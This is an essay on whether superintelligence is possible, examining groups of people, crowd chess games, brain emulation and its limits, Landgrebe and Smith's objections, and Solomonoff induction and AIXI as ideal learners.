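Natural selection designs things very slowly, because a useful change has to spread over many generations, and it cannot plan. In a giraffe, the nerve that controls the voice box runs from the brain all the way down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and comes back up. The route was short in the giraffe's fish-like ancestors, and evolution could only lengthen it gradually as necks grew. An engineer would have started again with a shorter route. Natural selection also solves a problem only if the solution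 helps some organism to reproduce, so it has never proved a theorem.

Evolution is a poor candidate for a superintelligence because it does not prove theorems. It produced people who do, but a designer need not have the abilities of the thing it designs. For example, the programmers who wrote the chess engine Stockfish would lose to it.

### Extraterrestrial minds

Nobody has observed an extraterrestrial mind, so we have no example of one smarter than a human. The size of the universe doesn't prove that such a mind is possible either. Some people feel that a universe so large must contain one, but this assumes that greater intelligence is physically possible, because no number of planets could produce something that violates the laws of nature.

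Even a signal from another civilisation might not prove that its senders were smarter than humans. Beings no cleverer than people could have technology that looks miraculous if they had a million more years of accumulated science. We would need to know how they solve new problems to tell whether they were more intelligent.

### Groups of people

The strongest candidates are groups of people. MacIver (2018), in *How to build a superintelligence*, argues that such groups are superintelligences, because they reason and can do things well beyond any individual's ability, and that people have been able to build them for about 100,000 years. AI Impacts notes that a hospital can treat many more kinds of illness than any one member of its staff. Robert Miles, in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, gives the example of SpaceX, which can design a better rocket than any single engineer could.

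Markets similarly combine what many traders know into a price, which may be why AI forecasters have found prediction markets hard to beat. But a market is a narrow system, because it produces only prices and cannot explain its forecast or design a rocket.

Psychologists have tried to test whether a group has a general intelligence of its own. In individuals, general intelligence is a single statistical factor that summarises how mental abilities tend to go together. In *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern in 699 people working in groups of two to five. At first, 40 groups of three worked on a set of tasks for up to five hours. Then 152 groups did puzzles, negotiations, moral decisions and brainstorming. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others.

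This collective factor accounted for about 43 percent of the differences in performance, according to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*. It also predicted how well groups would do on a further task, with a correlation of 0.52 for computer checkers and 0.28 for architectural design. Its correlation with the members' average intelligence was only 0.15, so average intelligence would explain about 2 percent (0.15 squared) of the differences between groups in this factor.

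The factor deserves little confidence because only one network of researchers has fully reproduced it. *g versus c*, a review covering 1,359 groups in 19 samples, reports that every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators succeeded, while every independent attempt failed partly or completely. According to *High-performing teams*, Bates and Gupta found that the members' average IQ explained around 80 percent of the differences between groups.

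Even if the collective intelligence factor is real, it doesn't show that superintelligence exists. It explains why some small groups do better than others, but the group with the highest collective intelligence in the study could still do worse than one clever person working alone.

### Kasparov against the world

Chess allows a direct comparison between a crowd and an individual. In 1999 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, played one game against the public, who chose their moves by vote. More than 58,000 people from over 75 countries took part, according to Microsoft (1999), which ran the game. They had 24 hours to choose each move, and four strong young players gave them public advice. Kasparov won in 62 moves.

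The crowd played well enough to still have chances of a draw after 50 moves, according to *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999). Inferior moves then narrowly won two votes in a row, and the crowd's choice at move 54 lost the game. Some people claimed to have stuffed the ballot at move 51, and a team member later showed that one person could supply 5 percent of the votes.

Nielsen, in *Kasparov versus the World*, sees the same game as a triumph of collaboration, because the team played far better than one would have expected of any member. He gives much of the credit to Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser who collected the best ideas from amateurs and grandmasters in a public tree of moves and replies. From move 10 to move 50, the team always played the move she recommended. An earlier crowd that coordinated differently had lost badly to Anatoly Karpov. The slow pace probably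 helped too. As one chess player commented on Nielsen's essay, people with a day per move can try out variations on a real board, so Kasparov's ability to calculate in his head was less of an advantage.

More recent crowds have had mixed results. Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 players in 2024, according to Paul's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*. In 2025 Magnus Carlsen drew against 143,000 in a variant of chess that shuffles the starting positions. That crowd nearly made a losing mistake on move five, when 35 percent voted for a move that loses a piece. The move failed by only 700 votes, according to TarjeiJS's *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. Good coordination brought these crowds roughly to the level of the best individual, but not far beyond it, where Stockfish is.

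### Why numbers do not add up to genius

Miles offers a simple model of this. Each member of a team suggests one idea, and the team uses the best. The quality of a person's ideas follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The average quality of the best of $n$ ideas then cannot exceed

$$100+20\sqrt{2\ln n},$$

which grows extremely slowly. The actual average is about 131 for ten people, 150 for a hundred and 165 for a thousand. (The averages in Miles's video are lower, but they flatten out in the same way.) All eight billion people alive would reach only about 228.

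Real teams may do worse, because people tend to have similar ideas and someone has to recognise the best one. A committee of Go players, for example, would probably have rejected a move that the program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It looked like a mistake to an expert watching, but it turned out to be close to decisive.

The model understates what groups can do, since its members never build on each other's ideas. Krush's tree let people do that, and so does science. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* argues that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity where Einstein succeeded. That seems right, but Einstein also relied on geometry that earlier mathematicians had developed, and he needed a friend's help to learn it. A research field can reach results that none of its members could have reached alone,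 though it may still need an unusual individual to take a particular step.

Some writers call firms superintelligent for a different reason. In *The singularity already happened*, Wei quotes a blogger who thinks firms are already the dangerous machine of science fiction, because they pursue profit and are very good at getting what they need. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang drew a similar comparison and suggested that fear of AI is a disguised fear of capitalism. In a reply to Chiang on Slate Star Codex, Alexander agrees that firms and future AI systems are both optimisers, but says that the resemblance proves nothing about whether such AI is possible. Similarly, the fact that stars run on fusion doesn't show that fusion power plants will never exist.

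The reply also applies to using firms as an existence proof. Stars prove that fusion is possible because fusion happens in them. Firms would likewise have to think better than people do, which is not the same as pursuing a goal relentlessly or having a lot of power. Alexander's own example is Facebook, whose employees all know that people value time with friends offline, although the company has no incentive to act on it.

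### One person or the best groups

Large organisations largely qualify if the comparison is with one person. Given a few months, a big university would outdo any individual at medicine, law, engineering and translation taken together, and would produce vastly more. But on work that can't be divided, such as a chess game or a novel, it can do little better than give the job to its most talented member. It also reacts slowly because, as Miles points out, adding people lets a group get more done but doesn't make any of them think faster. Organisations therefore prove that something can have much broader abilities than a person, but not that anything can think much better than the best person in every field. Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence also excludes them.

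If the comparison is with humanity's best organised groups, those groups cannot beat themselves, but a larger group might. The world has several million researchers, easily enough to put in the 200,000 person-years that DeepMind's example allows the human experts within a single year. But extra people help only with work that can be done at the same time. If the experts spend two of their ten years on steps that each depend on the result of the one before, even all of humanity would need at least two years, and would miss the target of being ten times faster. Nothing yet found in nature passes that test across virtually all tasks.

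## Would a faster simulated brain count as proof?

Groups of people fall short of DeepMind's threshold partly because adding members doesn't make anyone think faster. A computer simulation of a person might think faster. If a computer can simulate any finite physical system, it can simulate a brain. A faster computer could then run the simulation faster, and more computers could run copies of it. This suggests a way to derive the possibility of superintelligence from physics, without finding an example in nature or understanding how intelligence works.

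A brain emulation is a simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses emulation to argue that machines will reach the human level. He says the brain appears to be a machine, like every other organ, because it consists of parts that obey laws. He concludes that people will be able to emulate it, probably within centuries, and that the emulation will behave roughly as a person does. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so the argument doesn't depend on whether an emulation would be conscious. He admits that the argument fails if the brain is steered by something non-physical that nobody can reproduce, but he sees little evidence for that.

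Getting above the human level takes another step. Chalmers calls a method of producing intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Programming and machine learning are probably extendible, since people keep improving them. Having children is not, because nobody knows how to reliably produce geniuses that way. If people reach human-level AI by an extendible method, they should soon be able to go further.

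Brain emulation isn't clearly an extendible method, as Chalmers himself points out. Once an emulation is accurate, making it more accurate gives a better copy of the same person without making that person cleverer. He thinks emulation would still help, because researchers could modify the emulated brains, or fast emulated researchers could discover an extendible method. This prediction about research is plausible, but it isn't a proof.

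Even an extendible method may not increase intelligence much, because each round of improvement may add less than the one before, as Chalmers and Walsh both acknowledge. So without a prediction about how research will go, the argument has to rely on running the simulated brain faster and making copies of it.

### What speed and copies would add

A mind that runs at 10,000 times human speed does a thousand years of thinking in about 36 days. It could do ten years of study in a nine-hour working day. If someone asked it a question and waited one second, it would have nearly three hours to think about the answer. But it would have to wait about 190 of its own years for a bacterial culture that takes a week to grow.

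Copying an emulated brain also saves the effort of training each copy. Every human doctor has to go through medical school, but an emulated doctor could go through it once and then be copied with that knowledge intact. Genewein and colleagues list this among the main advantages of digital minds.

Suppose 20,000 emulated experts run at ten times human speed. In one year they do as much thinking as the 20,000 human experts in DeepMind's threshold do in ten. They are fast enough, but the threshold requires them to do reliably better than the human group, and they are the same kind of people with the same amount of time to think. Tools newer than the human group's 2010 technology might help them do slightly better.

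They lose even that if the work involves waiting for the outside world. Let $w$ be the number of years, out of the ten, that the human experts spend waiting for crops to grow or patients to recover, and let $s$ be the speed of the emulations. The emulated group then needs

$$T = w+\frac{10-w}{s}\ \text{years}.$$

With one year of waiting and $s=10$, the job takes 1.9 years, nearly twice the one-year target. With three years of waiting, the job takes at least three years at any speed. Genewein and colleagues count the pace of the physical world among the limits on any ASI, so this problem isn't specific to emulations. A cleverer system might need fewer experiments, though, while faster experts could run only experiments that people like them could think of.

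A large enough increase in speed probably meets the threshold for work that requires only thought. At 10,000 times human speed, the 20,000 experts would do 200 million person-years of thinking in a year, a thousand times as much as their human rivals. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would amount to an ASI. That seems right for mathematics or software.

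It matters whose brains are copied. Human groups gain from dividing the work and from having members who think differently, and Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how much near-identical AI systems can gain from thinking differently. Twenty thousand copies of one physicist would tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. It would help if each spent ten subjective years, an afternoon and evening of real time, on a different subject, but a physicist with no ear for music would probably still make a poor composer. An emulated research field would be more convincing if it started from thousands of different brains.

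### Is a faster mind a more intelligent one?

A dog that thought 10,000 times faster still couldn't prove a theorem, even in a thousand years, because proving theorems requires an ability that dogs lack and speed doesn't supply. Chalmers likewise holds that making a system faster without changing anything else does not make it more intelligent.

People may be in the dog's position with respect to some ideas, but unlike a dog, they can write down what they learn and build on it later. They can also follow a program's instructions by hand, which no dog could do. A patient clerk with unlimited paper could do anything a Turing machine does, so a sufficiently fast person could work through any program, including that of a much better mind.

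But the person would first need the program, and finding it is the hard part. Someone who has never played chess could beat a grandmaster by working through Stockfish's code with a pencil, and would learn very little about chess. A fast enough human mind could in principle carry out any computation, but speed doesn't guarantee that it would find a better way of thinking, even in a million years.

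A simulated team of experts running at 10,000 times human speed would be what Bostrom calls a speed superintelligence, and building one would prove that this kind is possible. It would not show whether anything can think in a better way than people do.

### Can a computer simulate any physical system?

The claim that a computer can simulate a brain grew out of the more modest Church-Turing thesis, the thesis that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person can calculate by following a mechanical procedure. Nobody can prove this rigorously, because it proposes a meaning for the informal idea of a "mechanical procedure". Fox (2024) notes in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Turing described the thesis as "between a theorem and a definition".

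In 1985 David Deutsch turned the Church-Turing thesis into a claim about nature, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. This is now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. Ordinary Turing machines can't do this for quantum systems in the strict sense Deutsch intended, so he introduced the idea of a universal quantum computer, which can.

Fox gives the main argument for a slightly weaker version, which concerns only what a physical system can calculate. As far as anyone knows, everything in the universe obeys quantum mechanics. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps extremely slowly. So an ordinary computer can calculate anything a physical process can.

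This is good evidence, but it generalises from tested physics to all physics, and nobody yet has a complete quantum theory of gravity, so the principle remains a conjecture. If Penrose is right about the brain, the principle is false, although Chalmers points out that engineers might then build artificial minds that use the same physics.

The words "extremely slowly" cause a separate problem. A full description of 300 two-state quantum particles generally takes $2^{300}$ numbers, or about $10^{90}$, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If human thought depended on quantum effects on that scale, an ordinary computer could emulate a brain in principle but would never finish a single thought, so the step about running the simulation faster would be false.

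Practical brain models avoid the problem by leaving such effects out. A typical model treats a neuron as a unit that adds up incoming signals and fires when the total is high enough. The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle can't establish whether a model this simple keeps everything that matters for intelligence, because that is a question about biology.

### Landgrebe and Smith's objection

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith agree that the mind is physical but reject the simulation argument. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026), they argue that nobody will ever have the models a simulation needs. A computer reproduces a system's behaviour by running a mathematical model of it, so more computing power is useless without an adequate model. They think explicit equations can capture only certain fairly orderly systems. They class brains and their surroundings as "complex systems",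 which evolve, depend on context, constantly exchange energy with their environment and have no fixed set of possible states.

Their formal argument is about ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history is the same as the average over all the histories that could have happened. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin decides whether the player's wealth goes up by half or down by 40 percent, which means multiplying it by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average growth per round across all players, and the long-run growth for a single player, are

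$$\frac{1.5+0.6}{2}=1.05 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{1.5\times0.6}\approx0.949.$$

Average wealth grows by 5 percent a round while the typical player loses about 5 percent. After two rounds, a player who started with $100 has $225, $90, $90 or $36, with equal probability. The average is $110.25, but three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds the average is about $13,150 and the typical player has 52 cents. Only about one player in seven is ahead, and a few enormous winners account for the high average.

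According to Landgrebe and Smith, machine learning has trouble with such processes because it learns from past samples, and its guarantees hold only if the future resembles them. They argue that human behaviour never settles into a stable pattern, so no sample of it is adequate. They raise a similar objection to a well-known theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. The theorem is non-constructive, so it doesn't show that training would find the right network, and it assumes that there is a fixed function to approximate.

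But the gamble is a poor example of something that nobody can model. Its rules fit in one sentence, and anyone with a coin can simulate it perfectly. Landgrebe and Smith admit that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which they consider far less regular. If so, non-ergodicity alone can't be what makes a system impossible to model. Modelling a brain depends on whether people can discover the rules it follows, and the mathematics of averages doesn't settle that.

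They also reply to the argument from physics. Even if the laws are computable, simulating a brain would require its starting state, which is the quantum state of about $10^{26}$ interacting particles, together with the surroundings. Nobody could measure that. They are surely right, and this rules out predicting exactly what a particular person will do next year. It matters much less for building something intelligent. A night's sleep rearranges a huge number of those particles, and people wake up about as intelligent as they were the day before. One exact state may be impossible to copy, but a great many other states would also produce intelligence, just as many different flows of water would make a good waterfall at Niagara.

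Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single history and could not forecast an open-ended world. But they also define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to such a world without preparation, which they say human brains do. An exact simulation of a brain would respond just as well.

Finally, their argument is about feasibility. They grant that simulating a brain may be possible in principle, but claim that people can't in practice obtain the model it would require.

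### Does an intelligent machine need to copy a brain?

The computer scientist William Rapaport had already made a related criticism of the book in which Landgrebe and Smith first set out their case. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) distinguishes two meanings of "cannot", that no currently known mathematics can model complex systems and that no mathematics ever could. He says Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but support it with evidence for the first and with the opinions of eminent physicists. A real impossibility proof would look like Turing's for the halting problem, which shows that a program able to decide whether any given program stops would lead to a contradiction.

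The newer paper doesn't fill this gap. Landgrebe and Smith say they don't think the human mind can create the necessary mathematics, which is a prediction about what mathematicians will be able to do.

Rapaport also denies that a machine needs a perfect model of anything. People drive cars and hold conversations with very incomplete knowledge of the world, and they make mistakes. A human-level AI would only have to perform somewhere within the human range. A superintelligence would have to do better than people, but that is still far from perfection.

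Landgrebe and Smith assume in their book that emulating the brain is the only way to engineer human-level intelligence. Rapaport compares this to arguing that nobody can reach the Moon because no ladder is long enough. Stockfish is a small example of another approach, since it plays better chess than any grandmaster without copying a grandmaster's brain. Today's language models don't copy brains either. Landgrebe and Smith doubt that the models' test scores show general ability, but that is a dispute about evidence from existing machines.

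Emulation is appealing, though, because an accurate enough copy of a human mind must be as capable as the original, even if nobody understands why. A machine designed some other way comes with no such guarantee, so people have to test it to find out what it can do.

### How far brain emulation has got

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses a stricter definition of emulation than Chalmers does. An emulation has to produce a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, while a simulation only has to match the outputs. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

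The table combines their figures with those in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by one of the same researchers.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Neurons recorded at once | Computer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Complete | About half | Basic senses and crawling |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Tens of thousands | Whole brain, tested mainly on feeding and grooming |
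| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2 percent of the brain | About a million | Parts of the brain, such as 50,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007 percent of the brain | Small samples in patients | Whole brain, with guessed wiring |

Biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but nobody has yet faithfully emulated the worm, partly because wiring alone doesn't determine what neurons do. One team used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring map didn't predict, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they aren't wired to.

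Simulations of fly brains have attracted the most attention in 2026. In March the startup Eon Systems showed a model of a fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections, controlling a virtual body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes a video in which the fly rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. The brain model itself dated from 2024, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, and Eon had not released the new part, which connected the model to the body.

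Eon reports 91 percent accuracy in reproducing behaviour, but Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* mentions two large gaps. The scan covered only the brain, so the team couldn't trace the real motor neurons and linked the brain's signals to ready-made movements instead. The simulated neurons also can't change their connections, so the simulated fly forms no long-term memories. The second gap would ruin the argument from speed if simulated human brains had it too, because a mind that can't remember its own conclusions gains little from a thousand years of thought.

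A newer map covers the male fly's whole central nervous system, which has 166,700 neurons according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). Its release led to many videos in which virtual flies appeared to play computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of the demos whose code he could locate did not really run from sensation through to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been trained so heavily on one song that it couldn't play others.

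*The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) shows how misleading such videos can be. Tuthill and his colleagues connected a worm's wiring to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The virtual fly walked very much like a real one, although worms have no legs. Lifelike behaviour is therefore weak evidence that anyone has copied a brain. A similar hybrid that outperformed every human scientist would still be superintelligent, but its ability might come from the training rather than the brain.

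For mammals, the obstacles are cost and missing data. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the price of mapping one neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The Asimov Press essay suggests that newer methods could map a mouse brain for $100 million, or about $1.43 per neuron. At that rate, a human brain would cost around $120 billion if human neurons were no harder to trace. Its author thinks a human emulation will probably arrive within the next few decades.

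Preserved brain tissue doesn't change, so researchers can wait for better microscopes to map it. Recording a living brain is harder, and no method has yet captured 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of large brains to stay sparse for the foreseeable future. Researchers would have to infer how each neuron behaves from its structure and chemistry, which they can't yet do reliably even in a worm. These limits are the best evidence for Landgrebe and Smith's pessimism, though they are limits of present technique.

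Nobody has shown that a human emulation would run fast, either. Eon's Michael Andregg argues that digital minds could far outpace biological ones because transistors work billions of times faster than neurons. But simulating one mouse neuron takes between 0.3 and 4 million operations a second, and in large simulations the main delays come from storing data and moving it between chips. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. They estimated the wiring from a coarse brain scan and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of the usual number of connections. Even so, five minutes of brain activity took ten hours to compute. To run at 10,000 times human speed, the simulation would have to be 1.2 million times faster.

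## What does information theory prove about ideal intelligence?

Brain emulation starts from a human mind and tries to make it faster, while the argument from information theory starts from an ideal learner with unlimited memory and computing time. Mathematicians have defined such a learner and proved theorems about how well it would do. If people fall short of that ideal, something better than a person is at least logically possible.

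The ideal goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who around 1960 proposed a general rule for predicting the next item in a sequence. The rule favours simple explanations, so it needs an exact measure of simplicity.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, write it as

$$K(x)=\min_p\{\ell(p) : U(p)=x\},$$

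where $U$ is a universal Turing machine, $p$ is a program and $\ell(p)$ is the program's length in bits. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity, because a short loop prints it. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a trillion, because no program does much better than listing them. There are too few short programs for most strings to have one. Of all the strings of a given length, fewer than one in 1,000 can come from a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string itself.

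Switching to another universal machine changes a string's complexity by at most the length of an interpreter. A change of 500 bits hardly matters if the complexity is a billion bits, but it matters a great deal if the complexity is 50 bits.

No program can compute $K$ for every string. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. A slightly longer program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. This is a contradiction, because by definition only a program longer than a million bits can print that string.

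### Solomonoff induction

An intelligence test might give the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and ask for the next one. The expected answer is 10. But the formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for $k=1$ to 4, and then gives 58. Both answers fit the data, but people choose 10 because "add two" is simpler.

Solomonoff induction keeps every computable hypothesis that fits the data and gives the simpler ones more weight. Each extra bit of program halves the weight. One way to picture this is to feed a universal machine random bits, by tossing a coin, and ask how likely its output is to begin with the string $x$. That probability is

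$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

To predict the bit that follows $x$, compare $M(x0)$ with $M(x1)$.

Suppose a machine has only three programs. Program 0 prints 000000…, 10 prints 010101… and 110 prints 011011…. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Let the true sequence be 011011…. All three programs get the first bit right. For the second bit, the weight for 0 is 1/2 and the weight for 1 is 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, so the predictor guesses 0 and is wrong. That eliminates the all-zeros program. For the third bit, the predictor guesses 0 by 1/4 to 1/8 and is wrong again. Only the correct program is left, so the predictor makes no more mistakes.

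The same reasoning gives a general bound. If the shortest program for a sequence has $K$ bits, the chance of typing it at random is $2^{-K}$, so $M$ never falls below $2^{-K}$ however much of the sequence has appeared. Let $p_n$ be the probability that the predictor gave to the correct $n$th bit. The product of all the $p_n$ is then at least $2^{-K}$. Since $1-p\le-\ln p$ for any probability $p$, it follows that

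$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}(1-p_n)\;\le\;-\ln\prod_{n=1}^{\infty}p_n\;\le\;K\ln 2\;\approx\;0.69\,K.$$

*Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) states the bound as $k\ln 2+O(1)$ for a sequence with a description of at most $k$ bits. The $O(1)$ is a constant that depends on the choice of machine. In the example above, $K$ is 3, so the total error cannot exceed 2.08, and the actual total is about 1.24.

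The number of outright mistakes is also limited. The predictor always guesses the bit it considers more likely, so whenever it is wrong, it had given the correct bit a probability of at most 1/2. Each mistake therefore at least halves the product, which can halve only $K$ times before reaching $2^{-K}$. If a 1,000-bit program generates an infinite sequence, the ideal predictor makes at most about 1,000 mistakes over the whole sequence.

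Many real sequences are partly random, and even a perfect predictor cannot foresee a coin toss. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that his method still learns the right probabilities, provided that some program can compute them. The expected sum of its squared errors is at most about $0.35K$, where $K$ is now the complexity of the probabilities. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a similar result for mistakes. If a predictor that already knew the probabilities would expect to make $E$ mistakes, Solomonoff induction expects at most

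$$E+K\ln 4+\sqrt{2EK\ln 16}.$$

If a coin lands heads three times in four, someone who knows this always guesses heads and expects to be wrong 250,000 times in a million tosses. If the coin's description takes 100 bits, Solomonoff induction makes at most about 12,000 more mistakes, an increase of about 5 percent.

The guarantees have two practical gaps. They limit the number of mistakes but not when the mistakes happen. If a program prints a million zeros and then switches to ones, the predictor will very probably miss the switch. The constant also makes the guarantees useless for short sequences. On an awkward machine where every program is at least 500 bits long, they guarantee nothing about the first 500 guesses.

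### Are people worse than the ideal predictor?

These theorems don't cover human performance, so proving that the ideal predictor is better than human also requires showing that there is a computable pattern that it learns and people miss.

Computers routinely use short programs to produce bits that look random, for example to encrypt messages. Suppose one of these programs, including its secret key, is 2,000 bits long. A person trying to predict a million bits of its output would get about 500,000 wrong. The ideal predictor would get at most about 2,000 wrong, plus a constant that depends on the choice of machine.

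A more general proof applies to anyone whose guesses a program could reproduce. That program can be used to generate a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the person's guess. The person gets every bit wrong, while the ideal predictor makes a limited number of mistakes because the sequence is computable. But the limit is roughly the number of bits it takes to describe the person. If that is a trillion, the theorem allows a trillion mistakes, and someone who makes one guess a second makes only about three billion guesses in a century. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the predictor would do better than the person within a lifetime. The encryption example is more convincing, though it is less general.

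The ideal predictor can never do much worse than a person over a whole sequence, because one of its hypotheses is a program that reproduces the person's predictions. If that program has $K$ bits, the ideal predictor's total "surprise", the sum of $-\log_2 p_n$, exceeds the person's by at most $K$ bits plus a constant. This bound holds even if the world is not computable, as long as the person is, which Penrose disputes.

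These results prove that a better-than-human predictor is logically possible, but not that its advantage would lie in anything people care about. A superintelligence needs to find patterns that people miss in medicine, law and engineering. Mistakes in those fields come partly from missed patterns and partly from chance, and the theorems don't establish how much comes from each. The results also depend on the preference for simplicity, since a predictor that gave every possible sequence equal weight would do no better than guessing.

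The ideal predictor can even do worse than a person on part of a sequence. Bauwens and Kuznetsov consider a system that has to label films as black-and-white or colour. The labelling rule is simple, but the films are enormously complex, and the guarantee covers errors on the films and labels together, not on the labels alone. Suppose the correct label is always 0, so a person who always says 0 never makes a mistake. Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved that, for suitably chosen items, the ideal predictor's total error on the labels can still grow without limit.

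The growth is extremely slow, and the error on each label still shrinks towards zero. A modified version of the predictor avoids the problem. But the result shows that "ideal" means best on a particular average, and that a person using a simple rule that suits a particular task can beat the predictor at it.

### How much can a few bits fix?

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* is the best-known informal version of the argument. It imagines a world where the average IQ is 140 on today's scale and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One day the stars begin to flicker, transmitting one bit a second, and they stop after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits. Researchers work out that the bits form a grid of 512 by 256 cells, and spend years on theories of what it depicts. A second grid arrives ten years later and a third ten years after that.

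By then the researchers have a good theory of the physics of another universe. They test it by showing brilliant students only the first 32 rows of a grid and checking whether the students' theories predict the other 224. The grids come from rather dim aliens who run the researchers' world as a simulation, and for whom the decades between grids pass in moments. The researchers eventually escape from the simulation.

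Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of the available data. He says that an ideal reasoner watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory.

One bit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, a limit stated in the story itself. A hypothesis that starts with a weight of $2^{-1000}$ therefore needs about 1,000 bits of evidence before it becomes likely. A single webcam frame contains millions of bits, so if they were all relevant, one frame could be enough to pick out a very complicated theory.

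Most of the data in three webcam frames of a falling apple isn't relevant. Successive frames are nearly identical, so the third adds little to the first two. More importantly, the data has to distinguish between Newton's theory of gravity and general relativity. In a tenth of a second, an apple falls about 5 centimetres. At the Earth's surface, general relativity changes Newton's answer by roughly one part in a billion, which here is less than the width of an atom. No webcam could detect that, so the frames fit both theories equally well.

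Suppose the program for general relativity is 300 bits longer than the Newtonian one. The odds against general relativity are then $2^{300}$ to 1, or about $10^{90}$ to 1, and they are the same after the third frame as before the first. The theory is "under consideration" only in the sense that Solomonoff induction considers every computable theory from the beginning. A few precise measurements of Mercury's orbit, which Newton's theory gets slightly wrong, would be far more useful for telling the two theories apart than a thousand more frames of the apple.

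Yudkowsky could reply that the picture contains indirect clues. An apple's colour depends on electromagnetism, which fits relativity much better than it fits Newton's physics, so the simplest theory of the whole scene might include relativity. But nobody has calculated the program lengths, and the program would also have to describe the apple, the lighting and the camera. The story is persuasive that much can be inferred from well-chosen data, but much less persuasive that relativity can be inferred from a picture of an apple.

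### AIXI and the Legg-Hutter score

Prediction is only part of intelligence, because an intelligent agent also has to act. In the standard model, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action $a$, and the environment returns an observation $o$ and a reward $r$, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. For a chess player, the reward might be 1 for winning a game and 0 at all other times.

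Marcus Hutter's agent AIXI joins Solomonoff induction to planning. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice of action at step $k$ in one line, where $m$ is the last step of its life:

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs $q$ that would produce a given history, as in Solomonoff induction. The square brackets contain the total future reward. The alternating sums and maxima describe how AIXI plans. AIXI averages over everything the environment might do next, assuming that AIXI will then choose the best action, and repeats this until the end of its lifetime.

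Planning lets AIXI give up a small reward now for a larger one later. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where an agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward or climb up for none. Sliding down then earns 16 times the reward for resting. A shortsighted agent would rest forever, but AIXI would climb once it had learned how the slide works.

Legg and Hutter define an agent's intelligence as its average success over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more:

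$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is its expected total reward in environment $\mu$. The total reward in any environment is at most 1. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because chess is only one of infinitely many environments, and Deep Blue fails in nearly all the others.

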